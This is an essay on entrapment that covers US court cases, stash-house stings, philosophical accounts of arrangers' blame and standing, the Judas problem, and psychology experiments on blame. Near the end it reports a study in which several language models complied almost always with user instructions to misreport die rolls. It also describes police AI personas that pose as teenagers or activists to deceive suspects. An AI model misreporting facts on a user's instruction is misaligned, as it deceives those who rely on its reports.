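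Jacobs (2013), in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)*, dissented on Cromitie's conviction. Cromitie had claimed to have wanted to attack America since he was seven, and Jacobs remarked in a footnote that he himself had wanted to be a fireman at that age. He argued that a general idea is not a design, and that entrapment is precisely the process of turning an idle thought into an act.

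The judges compared what happened with different alternatives, so they may both have been right. The majority imagined that a real terrorist had found Cromitie, while Jacobs imagined that nobody had, and thought he would have gone on stewing in his anger indefinitely. Posner's approach would have required prosecutors to show that a real recruiter with missiles was likely to turn up in Newburgh. The evidence of Cromitie's state of mind before the inducement was also a problem, since much of it came from Hussain, who, according to the trial judge, had lied on the witness stand.

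The test produced a strange result for the other three men. They had joined quickly when they heard about the money, so all the judges agreed that the men had not proved entrapment. Cromitie had the stronger defence because he had held out for months, although he had recruited for the plot and planted the devices.

Colleen McMahon, the trial judge, had to sentence each man to at least 25 years because the plan included firing Stinger missiles at military aircraft, a part that Hussain and the FBI had supplied. In July 2023 she ordered the release of the three lookouts. McMahon (2023), in *United States v. Williams*, called the men "hapless, easily manipulated and penurious petty criminals" and wrote that "the real lead conspirator was the United States". She had no doubt that the government had added the missiles to guarantee the 25-year minimum. The release took effect three months later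 (Sisak and Peltz, *Judge orders release of 3 of ‘Newburgh Four’ and assails FBI’s role*). McMahon (2024), in *United States of America v. James Cromitie*, also reduced Cromitie's sentence, writing that the 15 years he had served were at the upper end of what she would have chosen.

She objected to the size of the crime, but she did not find that the FBI had entrapped anybody, and the convictions stand. Once a court finds a defendant predisposed to some offence of the relevant kind, it does not usually ask whether he was predisposed to one this serious.

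### Robberies of houses that did not exist

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has used this power over the size of a crime in hundreds of cases. An undercover agent poses as a disgruntled drug courier and tells the target about a "stash house" where armed men guard a large amount of cocaine. He invites the target to bring a crew and rob the house. The house, the guards and the cocaine are imaginary, and agents arrest the crew when it gathers for the robbery. Federal law sets a ten-year minimum sentence for conspiring to distribute five kilograms of cocaine, so an agent can trigger the minimum by naming a larger amount.

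*USA Today* reported in 2013 that these stings had put more than 1,000 people in prison, and that the ATF had more than quadrupled its use of them since 2003. In Chicago, ATF stings between 2006 and 2013 led to charges against 94 people, 74 of them Black and 12 Hispanic. Chief Judge Ruben Castillo declined to dismiss those cases in 2018 but wrote that the method belonged to the past.

One of the Chicago defendants was Leslie Mayfield, who had left prison and found a job. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit recounts his claim that a co-worker, who was an informer, persistently tried to recruit him while he repeatedly resisted. The trial judge barred him from arguing entrapment, and the jury convicted him without hearing that it was a possible defence. A divided panel upheld the verdict, but in 2014 the full court ordered a new trial. It held that Mayfield had enough evidence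 of inducement and of his own reluctance for a jury to consider entrapment.

Prosecutors can reply that few honest people would agree to rob armed drug dealers, however large the reward, unless they were ready for violence. Under an objective test, this argument might defeat many of these defendants' entrapment claims. It is weaker as a reason for long sentences. Someone who would rob a corner dealer of an ounce has agreed to steal twenty kilograms only because an agent said that much was there.

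### Crimes that nobody reports

A theft or an assault leaves a victim who can call the police. When someone buys heroin or pays a bribe, both parties want to keep it secret, and the people harmed may not know about it. A child in an abusive photograph usually cannot report the person who buys it. If officers could never pose as customers, they would have to rely more on searches, phone taps and informers, which can intrude on more people, and in terrorism cases they might have to wait until someone had a real bomb.

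The Postal Service credited the operation that targeted Jacobson with 147 convictions. In 35 of those cases, it found evidence that the offender had produced illegal pictures or abused children. The police had strong reason to find these people. There was no such evidence in the other 112 cases, about three-quarters of the total, and Jacobson's case shows that some of those offenders might never have broken the law without the letters. O'Connor defended the slow approach by questionnaire, arguing that an unexpected offer of illegal pictures might shock innocent people or reach a child. But two years of sympathetic letters can also create the interest the inspectors are trying to detect.

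The argument from secrecy is strongest when the officer takes the place of a customer who would have come anyway. Suppose a dealer sells to anyone who rings, and there is a 99% chance that another buyer would have taken the packet that evening. The officer's call then raises the chance of a sale by at most one percentage point. Gardner's arms dealer could not excuse himself by saying that a competitor would have made the sale, because he did not sell in order to prevent the competitor's sale. The officer can cite the other buyer, because she buys the packet in order to stop the dealer's later sales. In a stash-house sting, by contrast, the agent invents the house, so no one would have set out to rob that house without the agent.

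Police can also design a trap that mainly catches people who are already offending. The FBI's guidelines allowed an inducement if agents had reason to believe that the people drawn to it would be predisposed. The standard example is a shop where undercover officers buy stolen goods. The person who brings in a stolen television has usually committed the theft before meeting the officers, and the only crime they have arranged is the sale.

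## Whether the arranger may blame or punish the person it set up

In 1864 a New York court became the first in the United States to consider an entrapment defence. It rejected the defence because God had not excused Eve when she said that the serpent beguiled her. Yaffe (2005), in *The Government Beguiled Me*, points out that the comparison omits part of the complaint, since defendants who claim entrapment object that the government tempted them, not just that somebody did. A man whose friend talks him into selling drugs has no defence, but he may go free if the friend turns out to be an undercover officer, even though he heard the same words and believed the same things about the speaker.

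The problem of private entrapment arises when the police tempt one man into a crime and a friend tempts another into the same crime. The two men act alike and have the same thoughts, so it is hard to see how one could be less guilty. Yaffe thinks that explaining the acquittal of entrapped people as a way to discipline the police only postpones the problem. Under the Model Penal Code, officers are at fault for risking the capture of people who are not ready to offend. But creating a risk is bad only if the thing risked is bad, so there must be something bad about catching an unready person. If it is bad because he is not really guilty, then the man whose friend tempted him is not really guilty either.

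A few scholars accept that conclusion. Ronald Allen, Melissa Luttrell and Anne Kreeger would excuse anyone who gave in to an offer above the market rate, whoever made it. Most other scholars want to keep the distinction.

### Tempters who want a crime

For Yaffe, the difference is what the tempter wants. A drug dealer wants a sale and would be just as happy with a legal one, while police who entrap somebody want him to break the law. Suppose the inspectors who wrote to Jacobson had a real competitor selling the same illegal pictures, and the legislature then legalized half the catalogue. The inspectors would remove the legal items, because they couldn't arrest anyone for ordering them, while the competitor would keep selling everything. Yaffe says that the police "track" illegality as a heat-seeking missile tracks heat. If their target turns down one offer, they look for another that he will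 accept.

Yaffe explains why this affects guilt by proposing that an offender deserves punishment only if the law at some point gave him a reason to refrain and he chose the act anyway. A reason cannot guide a choice if it counts equally against every option. If a state punished people both for killing an attacker and for letting the attacker kill them, someone under attack would break the law whatever he did, so the law would give him no reason to prefer either course. Yaffe thinks persistent police put their target in a milder version of this position.

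Suppose each offer has a 30% chance of success, and the police will make up to five more if the target refuses the first. He breaks the law if he accepts the first offer, but even if he refuses, there is an 83% chance that he will break it later (1 − 0.7⁵). Refusing therefore lowers the chance of a crime by only 17 percentage points, compared with 100 if the police would make no more offers. Yaffe admits that he cannot say how small the difference must be before the target no longer deserves punishment.

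A ready offender had already decided to commit this kind of crime before the police arrived, when he had full legal reason to refrain. He therefore deserves punishment no matter who tempts him later.

On this account the tempter's aim is what matters, and being a police officer is only good evidence of that aim. Yaffe accepts that a private child-protection group could undermine its targets' guilt if it persistently lured them into buying illegal pictures so that prosecutors could charge them. The manager in version three is in a similar position if she would go on coaxing Sam until he stole. Her position in version two is different, because Yaffe counts something as a temptation only if the tempter presents the act as what it is, and she does not present it as stealing.

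The weakness in the argument is that the target can refuse every offer. Yaffe compares the ways the target might get the money, which are all illegal, but going without it is legal. It is also odd that police plans the target knows nothing about would weaken his reason to refuse today. Yaffe accepts this and concludes that guilt depends on more than a person's state of mind. It seems more natural to hold the plans against the police.

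### "Do this" and "Do not do this"

In 1985, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that an officer who invites a citizen to commit a crime is in effect telling him to do what legislators have told him not to do. Dworkin called this unfair and "conceptually incoherent".

Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?*, think the best version of the objection concerns the officer's aims, because his job is to prevent crimes and he is trying to bring one about. The incoherence can't be a contradiction in words, since an officer need not claim that the crime is legal or order anyone to commit it. A hint may be enough. Dworkin contrasts creating crimes with detecting them, but an officer can do both at once by talking someone into a sale and filming it. He cannot create a sale and also prevent it.

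Even so, allowing a small crime in order to prevent a large one is not incoherent. Police do this when they let a courier go so that he will lead them to his boss. Hill and colleagues conclude that the objection covers all entrapment only if officers have a duty never to create a crime, however many others it would prevent. That duty would also severely restrict undercover work, since officers sometimes help with minor crimes to keep their cover. Anyone who believes in such a duty can object to entrapment directly, without mentioning incoherence.

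A more modest version of the objection still counts against some stings. When police buy from a dealer who sells to anyone who calls, they create one sale to stop many others. But if Sherman would never have sold drugs without the informer's begging, his arrest prevented nothing. The objection would also apply to an officer who entraps people only to win promotion or meet an arrest quota. It therefore gives plausible results for both ready and unready offenders, but it rests on how well the police are doing their job, while Sherman's complaint is surely about what they did to him.

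Haeg (2022), in *Entrapment and Manipulation*, imagines two states that agree to each punish their own citizens for crimes committed in the other. State B then entraps a citizen of State A without State A's knowledge. State A has encouraged no crime, so it could punish the citizen without incoherence. Haeg thinks it should not, because he is still a victim of entrapment.

### What the trap does to the person in it

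Jeffrey Howard's account, which Stanhope criticized, does focus on the wrong done to the person entrapped. If inducing someone to do wrong subverts his capacity to reason and act well, then the informer wronged Sherman by wearing down his resistance. The ready dealer has little to complain about, since the officer's call hardly changes what he will do that evening. But a friend who begged Sherman for drugs in the same way would have subverted his capacities just as much. Howard's account can therefore explain why it is wrong to tempt Sherman without explaining why a court should spare him. According to Haeg, Howard himself doubts that it is wrong to punish people whom the police have entrapped.

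Haeg argues that punishing the person who was set up completes a wrong that began with the temptation. An entrapper wants his target to end up in prison and hides this from him. In one of Haeg's examples, John urges his colleague Linda to accept a job. Everything he says in its favour is true, but he hopes she will do badly there and that he will get an offer from the department she would prefer to join. John manipulates Linda, although she is fully responsible for her decision. Haeg thinks hiding an intention is wrong at least when the intention is bad for the other person. It is not always wrong, since a man planning to propose may invent a reason for a meeting.

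A manipulator wrongs his victim more seriously if his plan succeeds. Haeg compares him to a man who posts intimate photographs of his former girlfriend without her consent. Each person who looks at them makes the man's wrong to her worse, and so has a reason not to look. Similarly, a judge who sentences an entrapped defendant gives the entrapper what he wanted, and so has a reason not to impose the sentence. State A has this reason too, though Haeg thinks it is stronger for whoever set the trap.

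The account applies to some private tempters. Suppose James loves Amy, who loves Dylan, a reformed criminal whose record would earn him a long sentence. To get Dylan imprisoned, James reports a crime to the police and then talks Dylan into committing it before they arrive. If the crime is minor and has no victim, Haeg thinks the court should not punish Dylan, because doing so would carry out James's plan. If Dylan has hurt somebody, what the state owes the victim may outweigh this reason. If a friend had instead tempted Dylan for a share of the profits, Dylan could not object to punishment on this ground, because the friend would not be aiming at it.

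This solves the problem of private entrapment. The drawback is that two people could commit the same crime after hearing the same words, and only one should go free, because of a stranger's secret hope. Haeg replies that other people's intentions often matter in this way. Someone standing outside a bank during a robbery may be a lookout or a passer-by, depending on her own plans and perhaps on the robbers' too.

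Haeg allows traps for ready offenders on the ground that people can lose their complaint against manipulation, much as an attacker loses his complaint against force. The police must have good evidence that the target is likely to commit a crime at least as serious at some other time, when they could not easily catch him. This test leaves open how far ahead they may look. Sam seems unready if the manager considers a single shift away from the unwatched till, when he has only a 5% chance of stealing. If that chance is independent from one shift to the next, he has a 40% chance of stealing at least once in ten such shifts, and a 92% chance in fifty. The manager could then say that Sam was going to steal sooner or later and that she only chose the day. Police could say the same about many people if they looked far enough ahead, so Haeg's test needs a time limit.

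Haeg's account, unlike Yaffe's, covers the silent posting in version two, because the manager hides her hope of dismissing Sam. Haeg discusses a similar boss, who gets one employee to talk a second employee into breaking a rule so that the boss can fire the second employee without severance pay. Haeg concludes that the boss should not fire him on those terms. By the same reasoning, even the shop's owner has some reason not to dismiss Sam for the theft, though a weaker one than the manager's, because the owner did not set the trap and has lost £200.

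Katz, in *Entrapment Through the Lens of the Actio Libera in Causa*, compares the entrapping state to a man who wants to kill an enemy, goads him into attacking and then shoots him. The man would ordinarily have a right to defend himself, but he usually loses it by provoking the attack. Similarly, a state ordinarily justifies imprisoning someone by saying that he deserves it, and Katz suggests that it loses this justification if its own agents provoked the crime. (The Latin phrase in the title refers to actions that are free in their origin but not when the person carries them out.)

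Katz's comparison makes private entrapment less puzzling. In both cases, the entrapper loses a justification, and the target gains no excuse. A friend who tempts someone into crime has no power to imprison him, so the friend has no such justification to lose.

Katz also raises the difficulty that the target's free choice may break the causal link between the officer's visit and the prison sentence. The state can add that it meant to imprison him only if he committed a crime. That sounds innocent, just as nobody accuses a man of destroying other people's property because he plans to buy a car and then wreck it. This reply is less convincing when officers keep improving their offer until the target accepts. Another difficulty is that the comparison protects the hardened dealer as well as Sherman, since someone who goads a notorious brawler seems to forfeit self-defence as surely as someone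 who goads a peaceful man.

### "Who are you to blame me?"

A man who attacks his provoker has still committed an assault, and bystanders may blame him for it. Similarly, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described two replies that silence a critic by challenging his standing, without denying that the act was wrong. One is "look who's talking", for a critic who has done something similar. The other is "you're involved in it yourself", for a critic who ordered, requested or assisted the act he condemns. Todd, in *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, quotes Cohen's remark that such replies leave third parties "entirely free to criticize".

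They do so because they concern the critic's relation to the act, while guilt depends on what the wrongdoer knew and chose. If the manager in version two asks Sam how he could do such a thing, he can answer that she was hoping he would, but he can't say that to the owner.

An arranger may lose standing to blame even if she has done nothing wrong. *Theological Determinism and God’s Standing to Blame* gives an example in which criminals have kidnapped Jen's children and will harm them unless she gets somebody to hit her in anger, without telling him why. Jen, a psychologist, knows that her patient George, a peaceable man, is sensitive about his appearance. She insults him until he slaps her. George could have stopped himself and is at least partly to blame. Jen had an excellent reason for provoking him, but if she later gave the police a film of the session and pressed charges, she would be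 acting in bad faith. Blaming someone means taking a stand against what he did, and Jen wanted George to slap her and worked to make it happen.

Todd doubts that a blameless person ever loses her standing to blame merely by being involved. He thinks her standing depends on whether she is committed to the values that the wrongdoer violated. King disagrees, as the case of Charlie and the ice cream shop showed. The manager in version one had nobody else to post and hoped that Sam would be honest. On King's view, putting him there might be enough to take away her standing to blame him, but on Todd's view she keeps it if she cares about honesty as much as anyone else does. She may also blame him according to the argument from bad faith, because she never wanted the theft. Allowing her to blame him seems the better answer, provided that she did what she could to prevent the theft.

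In version two she may still care about honesty in general, and would be furious if Sam stole from her handbag. But she cannot sincerely object to this theft, because she needed it.

Someone who has lost the right to condemn a person may still have the right to act against him. The manager, for example, may still keep Sam away from the till. The legal scholar Hock Lai Ho argues that a state lacks the standing to condemn offenders for crimes it wrongfully instigated, but Haeg notes that many people think punishment has other justifications, such as protecting the public. Haeg would allow a state to punish a man whom its undercover agents had radicalized if he had become a serious danger. For less dangerous offenders, the state's loss of standing matters more than a private person's, because nobody else may punish in the state's place. The owner can still reproach Sam when the manager has to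 keep quiet, but if the state may not punish Sherman, he escapes punishment even if he is guilty.

### Whether God may condemn Judas

In Matthew's gospel, Jesus says that it would have been better for his betrayer never to have been born. On the Molinist view, God put Judas in his circumstances knowing what he would do there, so Judas might ask what right God has to condemn him. Todd separates this question from the problem of evil. God might have good reasons for the whole plan and still lack the standing to blame the people who carried it out, as Jen may lack the standing to blame George. Standing to blame doesn't require moral perfection either, since ordinary people are far from perfect and can often blame one another.

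In the earlier *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Todd rejected the idea that people could be responsible for acts a manipulator determines while the manipulator merely lacks the standing to blame them. *Manipulators and Moral Standing* (2019) offers three defences for philosophers who agree that manipulators cannot blame their victims but reject incompatibilism.

In his later paper, Todd concludes that God has standing to blame people as long as God gives them free will. He argues for this on two opposing views, open theism and the view that God determines everything. He then assumes that if a determining God can blame sinners, a Molinist God can too. That is reasonable to a point, since a Molinist God controls people less. But Todd's defence of the determining God depends on compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do. Molinists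 reject compatibilism, so they cannot use that defence and would have to show directly that a God who planned around Judas's treachery is still committed to loyalty.

*Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* argues that a determining God could not condemn sinners in good faith, but that this argument does not extend to Molinism. Judas's freedom alone cannot make the difference, because George was free too. It counts against Jen that she wanted George to hit her. A God who needed the betrayal would be in a similar position, but not one who would have preferred Judas to stay loyal.

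One way to tell these Gods apart uses Yaffe's idea of tracking. Suppose Judas would have refused thirty pieces of silver. A God who needed a betrayal would have arranged for the priests to offer more, or for another disciple to meet them. Such a God would know in advance, through middle knowledge, which offer would work, and so would never need a second attempt.

Christians may reply that Jesus was the victim of the betrayal, and that victims usually have the strongest right to blame. But Jen was also the victim of the slap, so the same reasoning would apply to her.

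Another reply, which the philosopher Richard Swinburne defends in *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), is that a creator has rights that no human arranger has. Parents may sometimes let one child suffer a little for the good of another, though a stranger may not, because the child owes them so much. People owe God far more than children owe their parents, so Swinburne thinks God may let them suffer more for one another's benefit, as long as God remains each person's benefactor on balance.

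This could answer the complaint that God wronged Judas by using him, but it does less to show that God may blame him. Parents who leave money out because they want their daughter to steal it still have the authority to punish her, but they cannot reproach her in good faith.

Swinburne also denies that God knows in advance what free people will do. On his view, God takes a risk with Judas, so a Molinist who borrows the argument uses it to defend much closer control. If it would have been better for Judas never to have been born, then God was not his benefactor on balance and, by Swinburne's own condition, had no right to use him.

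## How people divide blame between arranger and wrongdoer in experiments

Philosophers who write about arrangers often rely on readers' reactions to invented cases, such as Stringer's or Jen's. Psychologists have presented similar cases to large groups of people, changing one detail at a time to see whether it affects how people assign blame.

### A planned famine

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) recruited 78 American adults online to read about a small Eastern European country whose government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. Hungry industrial workers then hear on the government news channel that a nearby village has spare food, and they raid the village and kill innocent people. In one version the government destroys the food by accident, while in the other it wants to start a war and intends the workers to attack. Nothing in the story suggests that the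 workers know about the plot.

Readers blamed the government more when it had planned the famine than when the famine was an accident (average ratings of 6.27 and 5.05). They blamed the workers less when the famine was planned (4.35, against 5.32 for the accident), a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

The workers' rating fell by about as much as the government's rose, as if a fixed amount of blame had shifted between them. A second experiment, with 334 people, does not fit that explanation. This time the government always wanted the workers to attack a village called Shaki, but in one version they raided a different village. The government's ratings were almost identical (6.05 and 6.01), yet readers blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked Shaki (3.89 against 4.27, or 0.22 standard deviations). When the workers raided the other village, the government also did not foresee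 the raid, so the result might depend on its foresight as well as its intention.

Phillips and Shaw think that when a plan works out exactly, people see the planner as controlling the wrongdoer from a distance. They added three more stories and tested 189 people, then another 405. Readers who agreed that the arranger "made" the wrongdoer act tended to blame the wrongdoer less, and this accounted for much of the effect. How badly readers thought of the arranger did not account for much of it. In a final experiment with 300 people, readers rated the situation as about equally influential in both versions, so they were apparently not imagining a worse famine when the government planned it.

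This explanation is plausible but not secure. Wanting to go easy on the workers might instead lead people to agree that the government made them attack. Phillips and Shaw tested this reverse order in one experiment, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Readers may also have suspected that the government broadcast the news about the village as bait, which would make the story more like the coaxing in version three of the shop case than the silent posting in version two.

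### Foresight, intention and mind control

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which part of an arranger's behaviour affects how people assign blame. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories in which one person's act leads to another's and then to a death. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a nut into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and another man falls backwards and dies.

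The tourist's part varied from pure accident to mind control, in which he makes the businessman want to kill by putting a drug in the coffee. Readers rated both people from 1 to 7 for causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. The table gives the results for stories in which the second person meant to kill. The last column shows the fall in the second person's rating in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

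| Change in the first person's part | First person's rating | Second person's rating | Fall for second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the second person's act, instead of only foreseeing it | 3.86 → 4.95 | 5.83 → 5.47 | 0.24 |
| Also wants the death, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.13 → 6.11 | 5.44 → 4.87 | 0.35 |
| Controls the second person's mind, instead of changing his surroundings | 5.90 → 6.50 | 5.42 → 3.63 | 1.17 |

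Mind control had by far the largest effect and was the only change that brought the wrongdoer's average rating below the midpoint of 4. The rating fell only a little when the arranger worked through circumstances, as the manager does.

The comparison in the second row is the closest to the difference between versions one and two of the shop case, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment on mind control reused the version in which the first person wants the death and changes only the second person's surroundings. The second person scored 5.42 there, against 4.87 in the earlier experiment. This difference between two groups who read the same version is almost as large as the effect itself.

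In another of the experiments, whether the first person foresaw the second person's act made no clear difference. But the second person never intended the death, and the first never foresaw it, so the experiment did not test an arranger who predicts a deliberate wrong. Murray and Lombrozo also cite a 2014 study by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, which found that people distinguish manipulating someone from merely being able to manipulate him because one can predict him perfectly. This suggests that most people would not excuse Peter just because God knew what he would do.

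The wrongdoer's intention affected the arranger's rating too. An arranger who foresaw the death without wanting it was rated 5.74 if the wrongdoer did not want it either, but 5.13 if the wrongdoer meant to kill. Control at a distance does not explain this result, because the wrongdoer acted later and could not have controlled the arranger. Only mind control changed the wrongdoer's rating by clearly more than the wrongdoer's intention changed the arranger's.

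Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people consider how firmly an outcome depends on somebody's wishes. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he will find a way round it, whereas iron filings blocked from a magnet will stay where they are. The more of the steps an arranger intends, the more reliably the result follows his wishes and the less it seems to depend on anyone else's. Yaffe's police are like Romeo because they keep looking for an offer their target will accept.

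### The overdose and the ambulance

An earlier study, *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008), found no sign that an arranger's intention reduces the blame placed on the wrongdoer. In one of its stories, a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and then calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre deliberately ignores the call and he dies. In general, participants held a person more responsible for a result that the person had intended or foreseen. They blamed the ambulance centre slightly more than the wife. But they blamed the centre no less when the wife had meant to kill her husband than when she had made a mistake with his medicine.

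Phillips and Shaw point out that this wife wanted her husband to die, but did not want the centre to ignore her call. The government in their study wanted the workers to attack. If that explains the different results, people become more lenient towards the wrongdoer only when the arranger intends the wrongdoer's act, as the manager in version two intends Sam's theft, and not when the arranger merely wants the bad outcome.

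The order of events may also matter. In their *Supplementary Material*, Murray and Lombrozo report that when events are independent, people may treat the latest one as the main cause, but when the first event brings about the next, they may treat the first as the main cause. Hart and Honoré, who defended the rule about intervening acts, expected people to see the later person as more of a cause when the earlier one had only given him an opportunity.

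People have other reasons to blame someone who carries out another's plan. According to *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), such a person directly causes the outcome and has to think about where, when and how to bring it about. He knows what he is trying to do, even if he does not know why the other person wants it done.

### Selling the drug to someone else

Arrangers may also escape some blame because another person does the harm. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, tested this with a scenario about a drug company whose cancer drug makes little profit. In one version, the company raises the price from $3 a pill to $9. In the other, it sells the rights to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. The researchers asked 150 people either how unethical the first company's behaviour was or which version was worse.

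People who read only one version rated the direct price rise worse (6.85 out of 10) than the sale (5.05), although the sale led to a higher price. People who read both versions rated the sale as more unethical, with an average of 0.94 on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers meant the sale was worse. The same reversal occurred in stories about toxic land and a polluting power station.

The seller might not have foreseen the smaller company's price rise, so Paharia and colleagues ran two more experiments in which the price always ended at $9. In one of the four versions, the seller knew what the smaller company would charge. In another, the seller kept the drug and paid the smaller company to sell it at $9, so it had control as well as knowledge. One group of 518 people each judged a single version, and another group of 43 each judged all four.

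| What the first company did | Judged alone | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing the new price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another company to charge the new price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

When people judged one version alone, they were somewhat more lenient towards the first company if it acted through another company, even if it knew or controlled the price. When they compared the versions, they were more lenient only if it was unclear what the first company knew. This supports Blomberg's view that Stringer is equally to blame whether he shoots Mouzone or gets Omar to do it. But 43 people are too few to rule out a small difference, and people who rate four similar stories in a row may try to be consistent.

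Paharia and colleagues think the leniency arises partly because people do not ask why someone acted indirectly. In a further experiment, 142 people read that the company knew the price would rise. The sale scored 4.40 when they rated it before considering that the company might have wanted to avoid bad publicity, and 5.42 when they considered this first. This suggests that people would judge the manager in the shop case more harshly if somebody asked them why she chose Sam.

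Phillips and Shaw cite work by Coffman (2011) in which people blamed someone less for selfish behaviour that went through an intermediary, even when that person knew what the intermediary would do and used the intermediary for that reason. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and Sany (2021) replicated a preference for indirect harm that Royzman and Baron had reported in 2002. For example, people prefer jumping out of a bullet's path, so that it hits someone else, to pulling that person in front of themselves. This preference concerns how harm reaches a victim, so it is only loosely related to harm through another person's free choice.

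### Telling a machine to make a profit

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied what people (the arrangers) do when they can get a machine (the wrongdoer) to cheat for them. In the study's task, people privately see ten rolls of a die and earn as many US cents as the numbers they report.

The first experiment assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting die rolls. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each roll. A third group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, which were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six, and about 50% were honest. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% were honest. A second experiment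 let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty under each method was almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make it easier for people to profit from cheating and still see themselves as honest, because they don't have to ask for it explicitly. Anyone who thought about the task could have predicted that the machine would report false numbers, because it had no other way to earn more. People who expected this would be arrangers, but others may have turned the dial towards profit without thinking about how the machine would earn it, which would be careless.

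People can also act worse when their intermediary is human. Paharia and colleagues mention a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which people were more willing to have a victim given electric shocks if they could direct someone else to do it. In a later experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent.

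Many of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though obeying would have earned them more. Three of the language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. An intermediary that rarely refuses makes the result depend more on the person giving the instructions. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective remedy. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Köbis and colleagues measured how people behaved in these experiments but did not measure how much others blamed them for it.

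### Whether ordinary judgments are right

These results suggest that people who heard the whole story would blame Sam slightly less in version two than in version one. This fits the views of Yaffe and Haeg, who both think that an arranger's aim affects whether a court should punish the person set up. But Sam's choice is the same in both versions, which seems a good reason to blame him equally. The experiments show that many people judge differently, though they could be wrong.

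It matters why people are lenient. If readers excuse the workers because they think the government's plan made it harder for them to refuse, they have misunderstood the story, since the workers were just as hungry when the famine was an accident. If readers mean only that the attack followed the government's wishes more reliably, that is true, but it is mainly a reason to blame the government. Showing that the workers are less guilty would take a further argument.

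The reversals that Paharia and colleagues found are a reason to be cautious about quick reactions to a single case, because selling the drug cannot be both better and worse than raising its price directly. They trust the side-by-side judgments more, because the leniency shrinks when people think about the company's motives. But they admit that comparison also has risks, since it can draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare, such as prices of $9 and $15.

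The ratings also combine separate questions. Murray and Lombrozo averaged answers about causation and blame. A participant who agreed that the workers "should be blamed" may have meant that they were guilty or that somebody ought to confront them. None of these experiments tested whether participants thought the arranger had wronged the person he set up or had the standing to blame that person.

Ordinary judgments of blame could affect real cases even if they are wrong. Phillips and Shaw suggest that jurors may blame a defendant more if the police created the temptation by accident than if they meant him to commit the crime. A juror who was lenient toward a defendant because the police had planned the crime would be relying on a reason that is not part of the American federal test of predisposition.

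## AI decoys in police stings

Police have posed as children and as customers online for decades. Officers used to write every message and find a suitable photograph themselves, but software can now do both. Some American forces have bought AI personas that chat with suspects, and others use AI to make adult officers look like teenagers in pictures.

### Overwatch

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police AI personas under the name Overwatch. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, based on public records and supported by Wired, brought the product to wide attention in April 2025. Police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for personas that could text suspects and talk to them on social media. Intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters"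 and "radicalized" activists.

According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, the software scans open social media for possible suspects, then adopts a persona. One persona is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen. She speaks the right dialect of Arabic and uses the encrypted messaging app Signal. Another is Jason, a shy, bilingual 14-year-old of Ecuadorian descent who has trouble talking to girls. Other personas include escorts, pimps and protesters.

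One known buyer is Pinal County, Arizona, where reports of the spending range from $360,000 to nearly half a million dollars. After six months of use, the sheriff's office had made no arrests with the system, though it was following a lead in an arson case. 404 Media knew of no arrests anywhere as of summer 2024. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then a county supervisor, asked for an explanation of the program, the chief deputy told him the details were "essentially trade secrets". Massive Blue would not say which departments use Overwatch or how many arrests it has produced. There is therefore little public evidence that the product works, and these accounts contain no identified case of entrapment.

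Personas that befriend protesters can do harm even if no one is arrested, because people may say less online if they suspect that a new acquaintance works for the police. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) considers whether such personas threaten the constitutional right to free speech.

### Younger faces

AI-altered photographs have already led to arrests. In Bloomfield, Connecticut, an officer used AI to make herself look younger and chatted online with a 24-year-old man. Police allege that he asked for pictures after she told him she was 14, and they charged him with enticing a minor. In nearby Hartford, police put three "age-reduced" images of a detective in an advertisement on a website they suspected of selling sex, including with minors. They arrested three men, aged 34, 56 and 85, who replied and went to meet her at a hotel after she made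 clear that she was 15.

The Advocate's *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026), which reports both stings, also describes a Texas case in which a man went to a park to meet a 13-year-old girl who was really a police officer. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Hartford police have used the technique for about two years. A lieutenant there said it spares them from using photographs of real children, which he thought would be unethical.

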